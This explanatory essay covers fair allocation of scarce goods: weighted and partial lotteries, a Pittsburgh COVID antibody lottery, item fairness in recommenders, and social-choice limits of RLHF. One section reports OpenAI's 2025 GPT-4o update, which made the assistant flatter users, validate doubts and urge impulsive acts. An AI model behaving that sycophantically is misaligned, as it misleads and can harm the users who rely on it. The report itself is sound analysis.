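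Suppose four employers each interview 250 of the same 1,000 applicants. If they share one ranking, the same 250 people get all 1,000 interviews and 750 people get none. If each employer holds a separate equal lottery, each person has a 0.75⁴ chance of getting no interview, so about 316 people get none. With separate weighted lotteries, the number would be somewhere between 316 and 750. But if the vendor held a single draw and sold the result to all four employers, 750 people would again get none.

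One refusal can also make later ones more likely. A patient who received good treatment earlier may have a longer life expectancy, and so get priority for the next scarce treatment. If many people start with similar claims, a lottery at the first stage makes it less likely that a tiny initial advantage decides every later allocation.

Jain and colleagues also argue from uncertainty. Predictors can only estimate people's claims, and often have too little information to tell them apart. In one widely used set of US census data, 95 per cent of people have recorded features that match both high earners and low earners. As with the care programme, equally accurate models can give different predictions for the same person, and removing somebody else from the training data can change that person's prediction. Jain and colleagues think it unfair to commit to one model's mistakes by treating its predictions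 as certain.

This argument differs from Broome's. As Piller explains, Broome thinks even an expert who knew the strength of every claim would have a reason to hold a lottery, so he does not see lotteries as a remedy for ignorance. Uncertainty alone is a weak reason to randomise a single decision. If the best estimates are 0.6 for one applicant and 0.5 for another, choosing the first does more good on average, however rough the estimates are. The argument is stronger when many institutions would repeat the same error, because the same person is then wrongly refused each time. Randomising can also show institutions how some of the people they would have refused perform.

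Judges disagree with one another about the same case, and with their own earlier decisions in similar ones. Jain and colleagues do not accept such inconsistency in human decisions as a substitute for a lottery, because it does not follow the strength of people's claims, and prejudice can concentrate the bad results on the same groups.

### What a lottery costs in accuracy

To measure how much benefit a lottery loses, Jain and colleagues simulated 1,000 people and gave each institution a slightly different estimate of every person's claim. They treated a claim as only the chance that a place would benefit the institution, such as the chance that an applicant turns out to be worth hiring. This assumption is unfavourable to lotteries, because a fixed ranking then gives the highest expected benefit. The loss from a full weighted lottery was larger when places were scarcer.

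They therefore also tested a partial lottery. With 250 places for 1,000 people, the 125 people with the strongest claims get a place outright, and the next 250 enter a weighted draw for the other 125 places. When most claims were close to the average, the partial lottery reduced expected benefit by about 2 per cent and, with more than two institutions, reduced the share of people refused everywhere by more than 20 per cent.

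The partial lottery does not fully answer Broome's complaint about cut-offs. The last person to enter the draw has a chance of nearly one in two, and the next person has none. This drop is about half as large as under a fixed ranking, but 625 people still have no chance.

Jain and colleagues then used Swiss records from 2003 on 78,294 unemployed people who had received no help. About 44 per cent of them stayed unemployed for at least a year. With places for a quarter of the people, a fixed ranking gave about 63 per cent of the places to people who would stay unemployed that long. The partial lottery reduced this share by only 0.8 per cent.

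Another method enters people in the draw when models disagree about them. The team trained 11 versions of a predictor, each on half of the training data. If all 11 versions put a person above the cut-off, that person got a place. If only some did, the person entered a draw, weighted by how many did. The table shows the results for three kinds of predictor: logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about a person; a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of questions; and a random forest, which combines many trees. Precision here is the share of places that went to people who stayed unemployed for at least a year.

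| Predictor | Capacity | Places decided by lottery | Precision of fixed ranking | Precision with lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 25% | 14% | 63.1% | 62.9% |
| Random forest | 25% | 32% | 64.3% | 64.1% |
| Decision tree | 25% | 74% | 62.9% | 61.5% |
| Logistic regression | 10% | 26% | 69.3% | 69.2% |
| Random forest | 10% | 57% | 71.3% | 70.8% |
| Decision tree | 10% | 97% | 69.5% | 64.6% |

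With a decision tree and places for 10 per cent of people, the versions agreed on almost nobody. An office that used only one version would have given out nearly all its places on the basis of which records happened to be in the training data. But the lottery also lowered precision by 4.9 percentage points in that case, compared with only 1.2 points when the same number of places were drawn among people near the cut-off. The small losses in the other rows therefore may not hold for every predictor and capacity.

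Another method holds an equal-chance lottery among people who are unlike most of those in the training data. With logistic regression and 250 places for 1,000 people, it would allocate about three places by lottery among 201 people. Each would have about a 1.5 per cent chance, which is very little for someone with a strong claim.

### A lottery for a scarce COVID-19 drug

Hospitals have used weighted lotteries to allocate medicines. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* (McCreary, Essien and colleagues, 2023) describes one at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, a health system with 35 hospitals. In December 2021 the health system learned it would receive 450 doses of an antibody drug that helped protect people with weak immune systems from COVID-19. More than 200,000 of its patients might have qualified for the drug.

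Simpler rules were common during the pandemic. For remdesivir, another scarce COVID-19 drug, some US states filled requests, sometimes in order of arrival, while others used formulas based on the number of patients in hospital, according to *Transparency, health equity, and strategies in state-based protocols for remdesivir allocation*. The Pittsburgh committee rejected both first come, first served and referral by doctors because it expected them to widen existing inequalities.

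The committee limited the first draw to the 10,834 patients with the most severely weakened immune systems. Staff found them by searching medical records, so nobody had to apply. Patients from disadvantaged neighbourhoods got two entries instead of one, because people there ran a higher risk of infection and were more likely to belong to groups with high death rates. Pennsylvania's guidelines did not allow the committee to consider race directly. The committee identified the neighbourhoods with an index of education, employment, housing and poverty.

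There were 12,634 entries for 450 doses, so a person with one entry had about a 3.6 per cent chance of getting a dose, and a person with two had about a 7.1 per cent chance. In an equal lottery, everyone would have had a 4.2 per cent chance.

| | Share of eligible patients | Share of doses offered | Share of doses received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged neighbourhoods | 16.6% | 29.1% | 28.8% |
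| Black patients | 7.1% | 9.1% | 2.4% |
| White patients | 90.7% | 89.3% | 94.4% |

The extra entries worked as intended for disadvantaged neighbourhoods, where 2.0 per cent of eligible patients received the drug in this round, compared with 1.0 per cent elsewhere. They also meant that 41 Black patients were offered a dose, compared with about 32 under an equal lottery. But only three of the 41 received it, when 12 would have if they had received it as often as White patients who were offered one.

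Only 125 of the 450 winners received the drug. Another 181 declined it, staff could not reach 86, and most of the rest turned out to be ineligible, for instance because they already had COVID-19. Staff were less likely to reach Black winners by telephone, and those they reached were less likely to accept and more likely to be ineligible. McCreary and colleagues suggest that calls from unfamiliar staff instead of the patients' own doctors contributed to refusals overall. Many who declined also mentioned the cost, because the drug was free but the injection sometimes was not.

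The health system repeated the lottery about every two weeks as new doses arrived. Everyone in the group eventually received an offer. The lottery ended on 23 February 2022 because supply had improved.

This was a partial lottery in Jain and colleagues' sense, because patients with less severe conditions had no chance in the first draw. It needed only two weights, so the committee did not have to score 10,834 people individually. But it was demanding to organise. The health system set up 22 treatment centres, arranged transport for some patients without a car and offered injections at home in one county.

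### Giving up benefit on purpose

A lottery sometimes gives a place to the person who needs it less. The philosopher Brad Hooker imagines that one person needs a medicine to save their life and another needs it to save their little finger. If a life is worth a thousand times as much as a finger, a weighted lottery might give the second person about one chance in a thousand of getting the medicine. Hooker sees no reason to take even that risk, and thinks it completely fair to give the medicine to the person who would die without it.

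Jain and colleagues discuss a similar case with one kidney and two patients. Suppose that the stronger patient would survive with probability c if given the kidney, the weaker one would survive with probability 1 − c, and neither would survive without it. If the lottery's weights are these probabilities, then

loss from the lottery = c − [c² + (1 − c)²] = (1 − c)(2c − 1)

| Chances of survival with the kidney | Survivors per 100 pairs, stronger patient always chosen | Survivors per 100 pairs, weighted lottery | Lives lost |
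|---|---|---|---|
| 51% and 49% | 51 | 50 | 1 |
| 75% and 25% | 75 | 62.5 | 12.5 |
| 99% and 1% | 99 | 98 | 1 |

A lottery seems reasonable to many people when the chances are 51 and 49 per cent, and absurd when they are 99 and 1. But the number of lives lost on average by using a lottery is the same in both cases, so it cannot explain why people judge them differently.

Piller explains the two cases by the different amounts of unfairness they involve. When the claims are nearly equal, always choosing the patient with the stronger claim takes a 49 per cent chance away from the other, and a lottery win for the other patient would overlook a claim that was only slightly stronger. When the claims are very unequal, the patient with the weaker claim loses only a 1 per cent chance, and a win for that patient would be very unfair to the other. Piller concludes that weighted lotteries are fair overall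 only when claims are similar, and quotes Broome's summary, which recommends lotteries for claims that are "equal or roughly equal".

If Piller is right, Jain and colleagues go further than Broome did when they require that everyone with any claim have a chance. Their partial lottery, which they offer partly in reply to Hooker, is closer to what Broome recommended. An institution would still have to decide which claims are similar enough. This matters most for pairs like 75 and 25 per cent, where a lottery loses 12.5 lives per 100 pairs.

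Broome also accepts that fairness can give way to benefit. *Fairness versus doing the most good* (Broome, 1994) discusses this conflict in medical rationing. *Kamm on fairness* (Broome, 1998) considers a choice between saving five people and saving one, and argues that only a coin toss would be fair, but that we should save the five anyway.

Jain and colleagues reply to the loss of benefit by arguing that anyone who thinks it better for a qualified person to have some chance than none can count that chance as a benefit in itself. They also suggest that the loss may be an illusion when predictions are uncertain. This second reply fits the Swiss results for logistic regression, where precision fell by 0.1 or 0.2 points, but not those for the decision tree with few places, where the team calculated the 4.9-point loss from people's actual outcomes.

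The proposal does not call for lotteries in every decision. A criminal court must judge each defendant on the evidence, not in comparison with other defendants, so drawing lots for verdicts would be unfair.

### Whether anyone can measure a claim

Sharadin (2016), in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*, summarises Broome's theory as matching each person's relative chance of winning to the relative strength of their claim. The philosophers James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood object that the lottery's weights are almost impossible to calculate, and that a lottery with the wrong weights is unfair.

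Piller replies that the weights are sometimes easy to calculate. If one person worked nine hours on a shared task and another worked one, the weights in a lottery for the reward would be obvious, although Piller would not hold a lottery when the claims are so unequal. Other comparisons have no exact answer. If one person may lose an arm and another may lose a finger, Piller puts the first person's claim at anywhere from about 75 to 98 per cent of the total. An institution could pick a number from that range at random and use it as that person's weight in the lottery.

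Jain and colleagues answer that a ranking also depends on uncertain judgements about people. This is true, but a weighted lottery needs more exact information. Suppose a hospital adds 0.5 to each of the three claims in the earlier example, making them 1.4, 1.1 and 1.0. The ranking stays the same, but the chances for a single place change from 45, 30 and 25 per cent to 40, 31 and 29. A hospital can rank patients without knowing which scale is right, but to run a weighted lottery it must know what a score of zero means. Most risk scores were not designed to measure what people are owed.

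A lottery also keeps some of the bias in the scores it uses. If a hospital measured patients' claims by predicted cost, Black patients would have smaller chances than equally sick White patients. They would no longer be certain to lose, but correcting what the score predicts would help them more. The Pittsburgh committee avoided some of these problems by using two broad levels, though this meant treating everyone within a level as having the same claim.

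### Whether a lottery excuses the shortage

A well-run lottery may make people more willing to accept a shortage of places. Eubanks made a similar complaint about rankings of homeless people, and a lottery could be an even better excuse for the shortage, because nobody seems responsible for its result.

However, people refused under a ranking are given a reason that concerns them, such as a low score, while people who lose a lottery can see that they lost because there was not enough. Voters and funders can also see from a published chance of 4 per cent how large the shortage is. Broome's theory supports a further reply, since it requires claims to be met as well as treated in proportion. On Piller's reading, the losers' claims remain unmet after the draw, so a government that could afford more places still has the same reason to provide them.

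The proportional part of the theory gives no such reason, since a programme with no places satisfies it. The Pittsburgh lottery is a weak test because the health system depended on doses that the federal government had bought and distributed, so it could not have ended the shortage by spending more, and because supply improved within about two months. A housing agency that held a draw every year would be a harder test, because its funders could build more homes but might find it easier to keep holding the draw.

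## Recommendation lists: what readers want against who gets seen

Recommender systems are programs that choose and order the articles, videos or jobs people see on a screen. Only one item can come first in a list, so these systems ration exposure, which is how often people see an item. Readers want the list to start with whatever suits them best, while authors and sellers want people to see their work even when something else would suit those people slightly better.

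### How attention falls with position

Greenwood and Garg (2026), in *Paper Skygest*, measured how much a high position matters on a feed they run on the social network Bluesky. The feed shows each user posts about research papers from the accounts they follow, newest first. Users were four times as likely to "like" a post that appeared at the top as one that never rose above fifth place. The feed does not sort posts by predicted interest, so the gap is unlikely to be due to better posts appearing at the top. Timing might explain some of it, because people may open the feed just after a friend has posted. Greenwood and Garg also cite a study of the National Bureau of Economic Research's email announcing new papers, which lists them in nearly random order. The paper listed first still got 33 per cent more views and 27 per cent more citations.

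Researchers often model this with a simple product, as *Equity vs. Equality* (2026) does for online shopping:

chance of a sale = chance that the item suits the user × chance that the user looks at its position

The second factor shrinks further down the list and is zero for items left off it. If the list has ten places, the eleventh-ranked item gets no sales, however well it suits the user.

### A model with two sides

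The simplest recommender shows each reader the item that suits them best. *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations* (Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg, NeurIPS 2024) tested this with research papers. On average, more than 47 per cent of the papers had less than a one-in-a-million chance of being shown to any reader, even when there were as many readers as papers.

Their model shows each reader one item, which the platform draws at random with probabilities it chooses. Let w_ij be the value of showing item j to reader i, such as the chance of a click, and let ρ_ij be the probability that the platform shows it. A click counts equally for the reader and the author. Then

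reader i's benefit = (sum over items of ρ_ij · w_ij) / (reader i's highest w_ij)

item j's benefit = (sum over readers of ρ_ij · w_ij) / (sum over readers of w_ij)

A reader who always sees their favourite has a benefit of 1, and so does an item that every reader always sees. The model compares each item with its own best case, so an unpopular item can count as fairly treated without getting nearly all the exposure.

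The platform then makes the lowest reader benefit as high as it can, under one constraint:

lowest item benefit ≥ γ · (highest achievable value of the lowest item benefit)

The number γ runs from 0, where the platform ignores items, to 1, where it treats the worst-off item as well as possible. The model applies max-min fairness to both readers and items. Greenwood and colleagues measure the price of fairness as the percentage fall in the worst-off reader's benefit when γ goes from 0 to 1.

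### Two readers and two items

Suppose each reader values their favourite at 0.9 and the other item at 0.1.

| Readers' favourites | γ | How often each reader sees the item they like less | Each reader's benefit | Worse-off item's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same item | 0 | Never | 1 | 0 |
| The same item | 0.5 | 25% of the time | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| The same item | 1 | 50% of the time | 0.56 | 0.50 |
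| Different items | Any | Never | 1 | 0.90 |

When both readers prefer the same item, any exposure for the other item reduces a reader's benefit, and strict fairness to items reduces each reader's benefit by 44 per cent. When they prefer different items, the platform can be fair to items without reducing either reader's benefit, because giving both readers their favourite is also the best it can do for the worse-off item.

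Greenwood and colleagues prove a more general version for two groups of readers who rank any number of items in exactly opposite orders. The price of fairness is lowest when the groups are the same size and rises as their sizes become more unequal. With the values above, it is zero for an even split. If three readers in four prefer the same item, it is 16 per cent, because the fourth reader gives the less popular item much of the exposure it needs.

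Fairness can leave readers worse off even when their tastes are evenly split. When there is a third item that both readers value at 0.5, it is nobody's favourite, but somebody must see it instead of something better. The loss to readers is then 21 per cent. It would still be 44 per cent if the two readers had the same tastes.

### Readers whose tastes the platform does not know

These results assume that the platform knows what people like. It knows little about newcomers, and a common solution is to assume that they have average tastes.

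Suppose a platform has a thriller, a romance and an atlas. One reader values the thriller at 0.9, the atlas at 0.2 and the romance at 0.1. Another values the romance at 0.9, the atlas at 0.2 and the thriller at 0.1. A newcomer shares one of these tastes, but the platform does not know which, so it estimates that the newcomer values the thriller at 0.5, the atlas at 0.2 and the romance at 0.5.

Without fairness to items, the platform shows the newcomer the thriller or the romance at random, which gives an average benefit of 56 per cent. With γ = 1, somebody has to see the atlas. The platform estimates that seeing it would reduce the newcomer's benefit by 0.3 and either of the others' by 0.7, so it shows the newcomer only the atlas. The newcomer's true benefit drops to 22 per cent, while the other two keep 84 per cent. If the platform had known the newcomer's taste, the newcomer would have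 kept 61 per cent under the same requirement.

The platform was trying to help the worst-off reader throughout, but at γ = 1 only one set of probabilities satisfies the constraint in this example, so it had no alternative to choose.

Greenwood and colleagues prove that this harm can be extreme. Their model has two opposite tastes and enough readers whose tastes are known. A platform that ignores fairness to items can then limit the loss from misjudging newcomers to half of the worst-off reader's benefit. If the platform must be strictly fair to items, the loss can come arbitrarily close to the whole benefit, and newcomers never see their favourite item.

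Readers with flexible tastes face a similar problem even when the platform knows them well. Farastu, Mattei and Burke, cited by Greenwood and colleagues, argue that these readers bear most of the burden of fairness to items, which gives everyone a reason to pretend to be pickier than they are.

### A test on computer-science papers

To measure these effects in practice, Greenwood and colleagues built a prototype recommender for arXiv, where researchers post papers before publication. The items were 14,307 computer-science papers from 2020, and the readers were 20,512 authors who had posted papers both that year and earlier. The prototype compared the words in each new paper with those in an author's earlier papers and used the closest match as the value w.

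The scores gave some indication of readers' interest. The longer version of *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations* (2024) reports that papers an author went on to cite had an average score of 0.124, compared with 0.041 for the rest.

In each of ten runs, the team drew 200 papers and 500 authors at random and solved the model for 50 values of γ. The worst-off reader lost fairly little from fairness to items up to a γ of about 0.9, but the loss rose steeply after that. When the team repeated the test with authors who worked on similar subjects, the loss was larger, as the theorem predicts. A platform could therefore avoid most of the loss by stopping a little short of the strictest standard.

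The result for newcomers did not match the worst case. The team hid the tastes of 10 per cent of the readers and compared their benefit with what they would have received if the prototype had known their tastes. The gap was smaller when the prototype had to be strictly fair to items. This is not very reassuring, because the hidden readers already did so badly without the fairness requirement that it could hardly make things worse for them. The requirement did, however, reduce what they would have received with known tastes, which narrowed the gap.

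No one read these recommendations, and similar wording is only a rough sign of interest. The prototype also recommended one paper to each reader, but real services usually show several.

### Longer lists

In *Equity by Design?*, Seputis, Timans and Verma (2026) tested lists of one, five and ten items on film ratings, Amazon reviews and simulated data. They required a minimum exposure for every item. The strictest requirement barely reduced users' average benefit when each person received one recommendation, but reduced it by 15 to 25 per cent when each received ten.

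Seputis and colleagues explain that a person has only one favourite, so a longer list also includes things they like less. Different people's favourites may be spread over many items, but each place added to the list makes it harder to give every item exposure without showing it to someone who would rather see something else.

Part of the contrast may arise because the film data had more films (1,680) than viewers (943). If each viewer is shown one film, at least 737 films go unseen under any rule, so the highest minimum exposure the platform can guarantee every film is zero. Requiring that minimum can't make viewers' recommendations worse. The other two datasets are better evidence because they had as many users as items, so with one recommendation per user, the strictest rule had to show every item once.

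A moderate requirement sometimes helped both sellers and buyers. In simulated sales with limited stock, it often increased the share of goods sold because it sent fewer buyers to sold-out items. But Seputis and colleagues treated every place on a list as equally visible, so their figures don't account for competition for the top places.

### What platforms have found

Kwai, a short-video app from the Chinese company Kuaishou, reserves some exposure for creators. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that picks 200 suitable viewers for each new video and controls 2 per cent of all exposure. It chooses people who are likely to open the app the next day and matches each with at most ten videos. Without that cap, the system assigned more than 10,000 videos to some viewers and none to many others.

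The first version increased the number of new videos that reached 1,000 views by 11.7 per cent, compared with a system that already favoured new videos. Later versions brought further gains, and after 21 days, 2.9 per cent more creators posted on a given day. The system supplies at most 200 of a video's first 1,000 views, so the rest must have come from the ordinary recommender, which serves viewers' interests. Some videos had apparently gone unseen because the platform had too little information about them, and a small amount of guaranteed exposure corrected this.

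Chen and colleagues state that viewers' activity and watch time did not fall, but they give no figures for either and do not report which videos lost views. Their evidence supports a small reserve for newcomers better than it supports equal exposure. Viewers' and creators' interests differ more on Kwai than in Greenwood and colleagues' model, because creators can see likes and comments but not how long somebody watched.

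Workers on Timee, a Japanese app for one-off shifts, save jobs they like and receive a message when the employer posts a shift. Timee used to recommend the jobs that workers were most likely to save, but many popular jobs rarely had shifts, while other employers could not find enough workers. In *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists*, Sekiya, Otani and colleagues (2026) designed a rule that gives more exposure to jobs with many shifts and unfilled places. In their simulation, the share of job-seekers who found work rose from 57.6 to 70.0 per cent.

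Timee then used the rule in Aomori prefecture from 12 January to 11 February 2026 and kept the old system in neighbouring Iwate. The new rule led to about nine more matches a day, and the share of recommended jobs that reached three or fewer workers in a day fell by about six percentage points. The total number of jobs workers saved did not fall detectably, and workers were slightly more likely to save any given recommendation, perhaps because they saw the same job less often.

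The trial compared only two prefectures, so a local event could have produced the extra matches, and the margin of error runs from almost no extra matches to about 18 a day. Still, the trial suggests that some conflicts between the two sides come from a badly chosen target. Saving a job does a worker little good if the employer never posts a shift. The hospital software that predicted cost instead of illness had a similar problem.

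The survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models can help when a platform has little data about a user or an item. It also reports that they often favour popular items less than older recommenders do, though they can amplify stereotypes. Sellers still compete for position when shopping agents choose products on a person's behalf. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found in tests that a product's place on the page affected whether agents chose it. When Google replaced the preview of its Gemini 2.5 Flash model with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top. Such an update could lose a seller customers even if the product, its price and what buyers wanted stayed the same.

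### When varied tastes stop helping

Varied tastes can ease a shortage when the things on offer differ, unlike the clinic's ten identical places. In *Preference-Informed Fairness*, Kim, Korolova and colleagues (2019) imagine a careers fair with three equally qualified students and one interview slot at each of three employers. If each student prefers a different employer, all three can have their first choice, and nobody envies anyone else. A rule that gives similar people similar chances at every employer would forbid this. Kim and colleagues therefore allow unequal treatment if each person likes their own result at least as much as some result that the equal-treatment rule would have permitted.

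The solution fails once a fourth student wants a slot that is already taken. The same problem arises on Timee when two workers want the last place on a shift. Videos and articles are easier to share because any number of people can watch or read them.

A platform can also waste the variety in its readers' tastes by applying fairness rules within small groups. The two readers in the earlier table have different favourites. If the platform required equal exposure for both items within each reader's own recommendations, both readers would lose 44 per cent of their benefit. They would lose nothing if it required equal exposure only across their combined recommendations. Greenwood and colleagues therefore advise platforms to apply such rules to the whole population.

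Varied tastes help only if the platform can show different things to different people. If the same two readers had to share a single recommendation, one of them would always see the wrong item. Choosing the item by coin toss would give each reader an average benefit of 56 per cent, the same as two readers with identical tastes receive under strict fairness to items.

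## One assistant for users who want opposite things

A recommender system can show different articles to different readers, but a chatbot's maker has to choose a default personality for everyone who never opens the settings. Some people want short, businesslike answers, and others want warmth and encouragement. OpenAI had to deal with both groups in 2025, when it first made ChatGPT's GPT-4o model too flattering and then took it away from people who loved it.

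### GPT-4o from the April update to its retirement

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company rates a model's answers during training on several measures, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The update added a measure based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main measure, which had kept flattery in check.

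Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the trial and released the update. Three days after completing the release, OpenAI began restoring the earlier version. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that "a single default can't capture every preference".

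On 7 August OpenAI launched GPT-5 and retired GPT-4o and several other models. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) reports that each account lost the old models as soon as it received GPT-5. One user complained that not everybody needs a coding model and that they relied on GPT-4o for creative work and "emotional nuance". Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression.

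Altman promised on 8 August to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users could select it again, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, but free users could not. On 15 August OpenAI made GPT-5's default personality warmer. Altman had said it should be warmer but "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o", TechRadar reported in *GPT-4o and older LLMs restored for paid ChatGPT users*.

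On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. Altman had promised "plenty of notice", and the company gave users 15 days. Business, enterprise and education customers could use GPT-4o in custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

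The 0.1 per cent figure is hard to interpret. If OpenAI counted everyone who used ChatGPT, the total included free users, who could not choose GPT-4o. If one user in 20 had access, for example, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those who had the choice. The figure also doesn't measure how much the model mattered to the people who still chose it.

### One default and a limited number of chips

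Any number of people can use a default personality at once without using it up, but it can be set only one way at a time. More computing power would not make it both reserved and effusive.

Keeping an old model available uses computing power, because the chips that run it may not receive enough requests to fill a batch. Suppose a set of chips can answer 1,000 requests a minute, but the old model receives only 50. Users of a newer model could have had most of the idle capacity.

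OpenAI blamed a shortage of chips when it restricted GPT-4.5, but when it retired GPT-4o, it said that doing so let it focus on improving the models most people use. That is a shortage of staff time more than of chips. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Model release notes* announced that the company was retiring two more little-used models to "better serve" its newer ones, a phrase that could refer to either shortage.

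### How many choices become one score

Companies commonly train assistants by reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer. A program called a reward model then learns a score r for each answer that fits these choices as well as possible, using the Bradley–Terry formula:

chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

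If 55 per cent of people prefer A, its score must be 0.2 higher than B's. The company then trains the assistant to give answers with high scores, while limiting how far it moves from its earlier behaviour. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a formula for the ideal result, which implies that

new odds of A against B = old odds × e^(k · (r_A − r_B))

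where k measures how strongly the company pushes the assistant towards high scores. The table assumes that the assistant used to give A and B equally often.

| k | How often the assistant gives answer A |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 10 | 88% |
| 20 | 98% |

Training an assistant on people's comparisons of answers treats disagreement as random error about which answer is better, as if everyone wanted the same thing. With strong training, a narrow majority of the people who compared answers can therefore determine almost everything the assistant does.

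The result also depends on who makes the comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that a model trained on the choices of an unrepresentative group of contractors does not reflect society's preferences. Thumbs-up buttons have a similar weakness because they record only the opinions of users who click them.

### A mild majority against a strong minority

Suppose 100 people use an assistant that can be either brief or warm, and their satisfaction runs from 0 to 1.

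| | Brief assistant | Warm assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 55 users | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Each of 45 users | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.375 | 0.68 |

If everyone chooses the style they prefer, the brief one wins 55 to 45. Each member of the majority gains 0.1 and each member of the minority loses 0.8.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a similar case. A company trains an assistant for college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families. Those wealthier applicants would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. Most users benefit slightly, but some poorer students never learn how they could afford college.

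Strong preferences can still influence the score if people choose inconsistently. Suppose a person whose satisfaction differs by d between two answers chooses their favourite with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−βd)), where a higher β means more consistent choices. With β = 5, members of the majority choose the brief answer 62 per cent of the time, while members of the minority choose the warm one 98 per cent of the time. The brief answer then wins 35 per cent of comparisons, so the assistant becomes warm. With β = 50, almost everyone chooses their favourite, and the brief answer wins about 55 per cent. The outcome for the minority therefore depends on how often members of the majority choose against their own preference.

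### The Borda count

The reward model in these examples has no information about who made each choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such missing information "hidden context" and prove that standard training then ranks answers by their Borda count. The Borda count is an eighteenth-century voting method that ranks candidates by their average position on the ballots. An answer's Borda count is the average chance that people prefer it to another possible answer.

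The proof uses the fact that, with unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, the best-fitting scores satisfy

Borda count of A = average over the candidates B of 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The right-hand side increases with r_A, so an answer with a higher Borda count must also have a higher score.

We can add a third candidate to the example, a gushing answer full of praise. Each user chooses consistently. The 55 users prefer brief to warm and warm to gushing, and the 45 prefer warm to gushing and gushing to brief.

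| Answer | Wins against brief | Wins against warm | Wins against gushing | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Warm | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Gushing | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

The warm answer now has the highest score, although a majority still prefers the brief one to each of the others. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this as a known failing of the Borda count. It helps the minority in this case, but only because the comparisons included the gushing answer, which nobody prefers to the warm one.

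Language models make this problem worse because they can produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives each answer less weight when there are many similar ones, but someone has to decide what counts as similar. They also report that many developers replace the individual choices on each pair of answers with the majority's choice before training. Training then ranks answers by how many others they beat, and the brief answer wins again. This way of preparing the data can therefore determine which group gets the answers it prefers.

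Users can also gain by lying about their preferences. If the 55 claimed to prefer the gushing answer to the warm one, the warm answer's Borda count would fall to 45 per cent and the brief answer would win with 55 per cent.

### Arrow's theorem

Every rule for combining rankings has some defect of this kind. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies a famous theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow to RLHF. Suppose there are at least three possible answers, and a rule turns people's rankings of them, whatever those rankings are, into one common ranking. Arrow proved that no rule can meet all four of these conditions:

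- **Unanimity:** if everyone prefers A to B, the common ranking puts A above B.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the common order of A and B depends only on how people order those two.
- **Transitivity:** if the common ranking puts A above B and B above C, it also puts A above C.
- **No dictator:** no single person's ranking always prevails.

Majority voting on each pair of answers fails the transitivity condition, as three people are enough to show.

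| Person | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Brief | Warm | Playful |
| Ben | Warm | Playful | Brief |
| Chloe | Playful | Brief | Warm |

Ana and Chloe prefer a brief assistant to a warm one, Ana and Ben prefer a warm one to a playful one, and Ben and Chloe prefer a playful one to a brief one. Whichever style the company makes the default, there is another that two of the three users would prefer.

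A reward model cannot represent this cycle, because its scores are numbers and numbers have an order, so it has to break another condition. In the Borda example it broke independence, since adding the gushing answer reversed the order of the other two. It can also break unanimity. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a reward model that calculates scores from a limited set of features can rank one answer above another even when everybody prefers the second.

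It is unclear how often cycles occur in practice. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that they become almost certain as the number of people making comparisons grows, but this cannot be true of every pattern of preferences. For example, if people differ only in how much warmth they like, and each prefers answers closer to their own ideal, majority voting produces no cycle however many people take part.

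Arrow's theorem concerns rankings, which do not record how strongly people feel. It would not apply to a company that could measure satisfaction on a common scale and choose the default with the highest average. It also does not apply if each user gets a different answer. Even where it does apply, the theorem does not imply that an assistant will behave erratically or that all rules are equally bad.

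An assistant can also vary its answers at random. A rule called a maximal lottery sets the probability of each answer so that no other mix of answers would win more than half of the comparisons against the chosen mix. For Ana, Ben and Chloe, each style would appear a third of the time. But when one answer beats every other, the lottery always picks that answer, so the 45 users who want warmth would always get a brief assistant.

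### How far average satisfaction can fall

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much satisfaction is lost because comparisons reveal so little about strength of feeling. They define distortion as

best achievable average satisfaction / average satisfaction with the trained assistant

in the worst case. If each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible answers, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

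(β / 2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

With β = 5 this is about 2.5, so average satisfaction may be only 40 per cent of what was possible.

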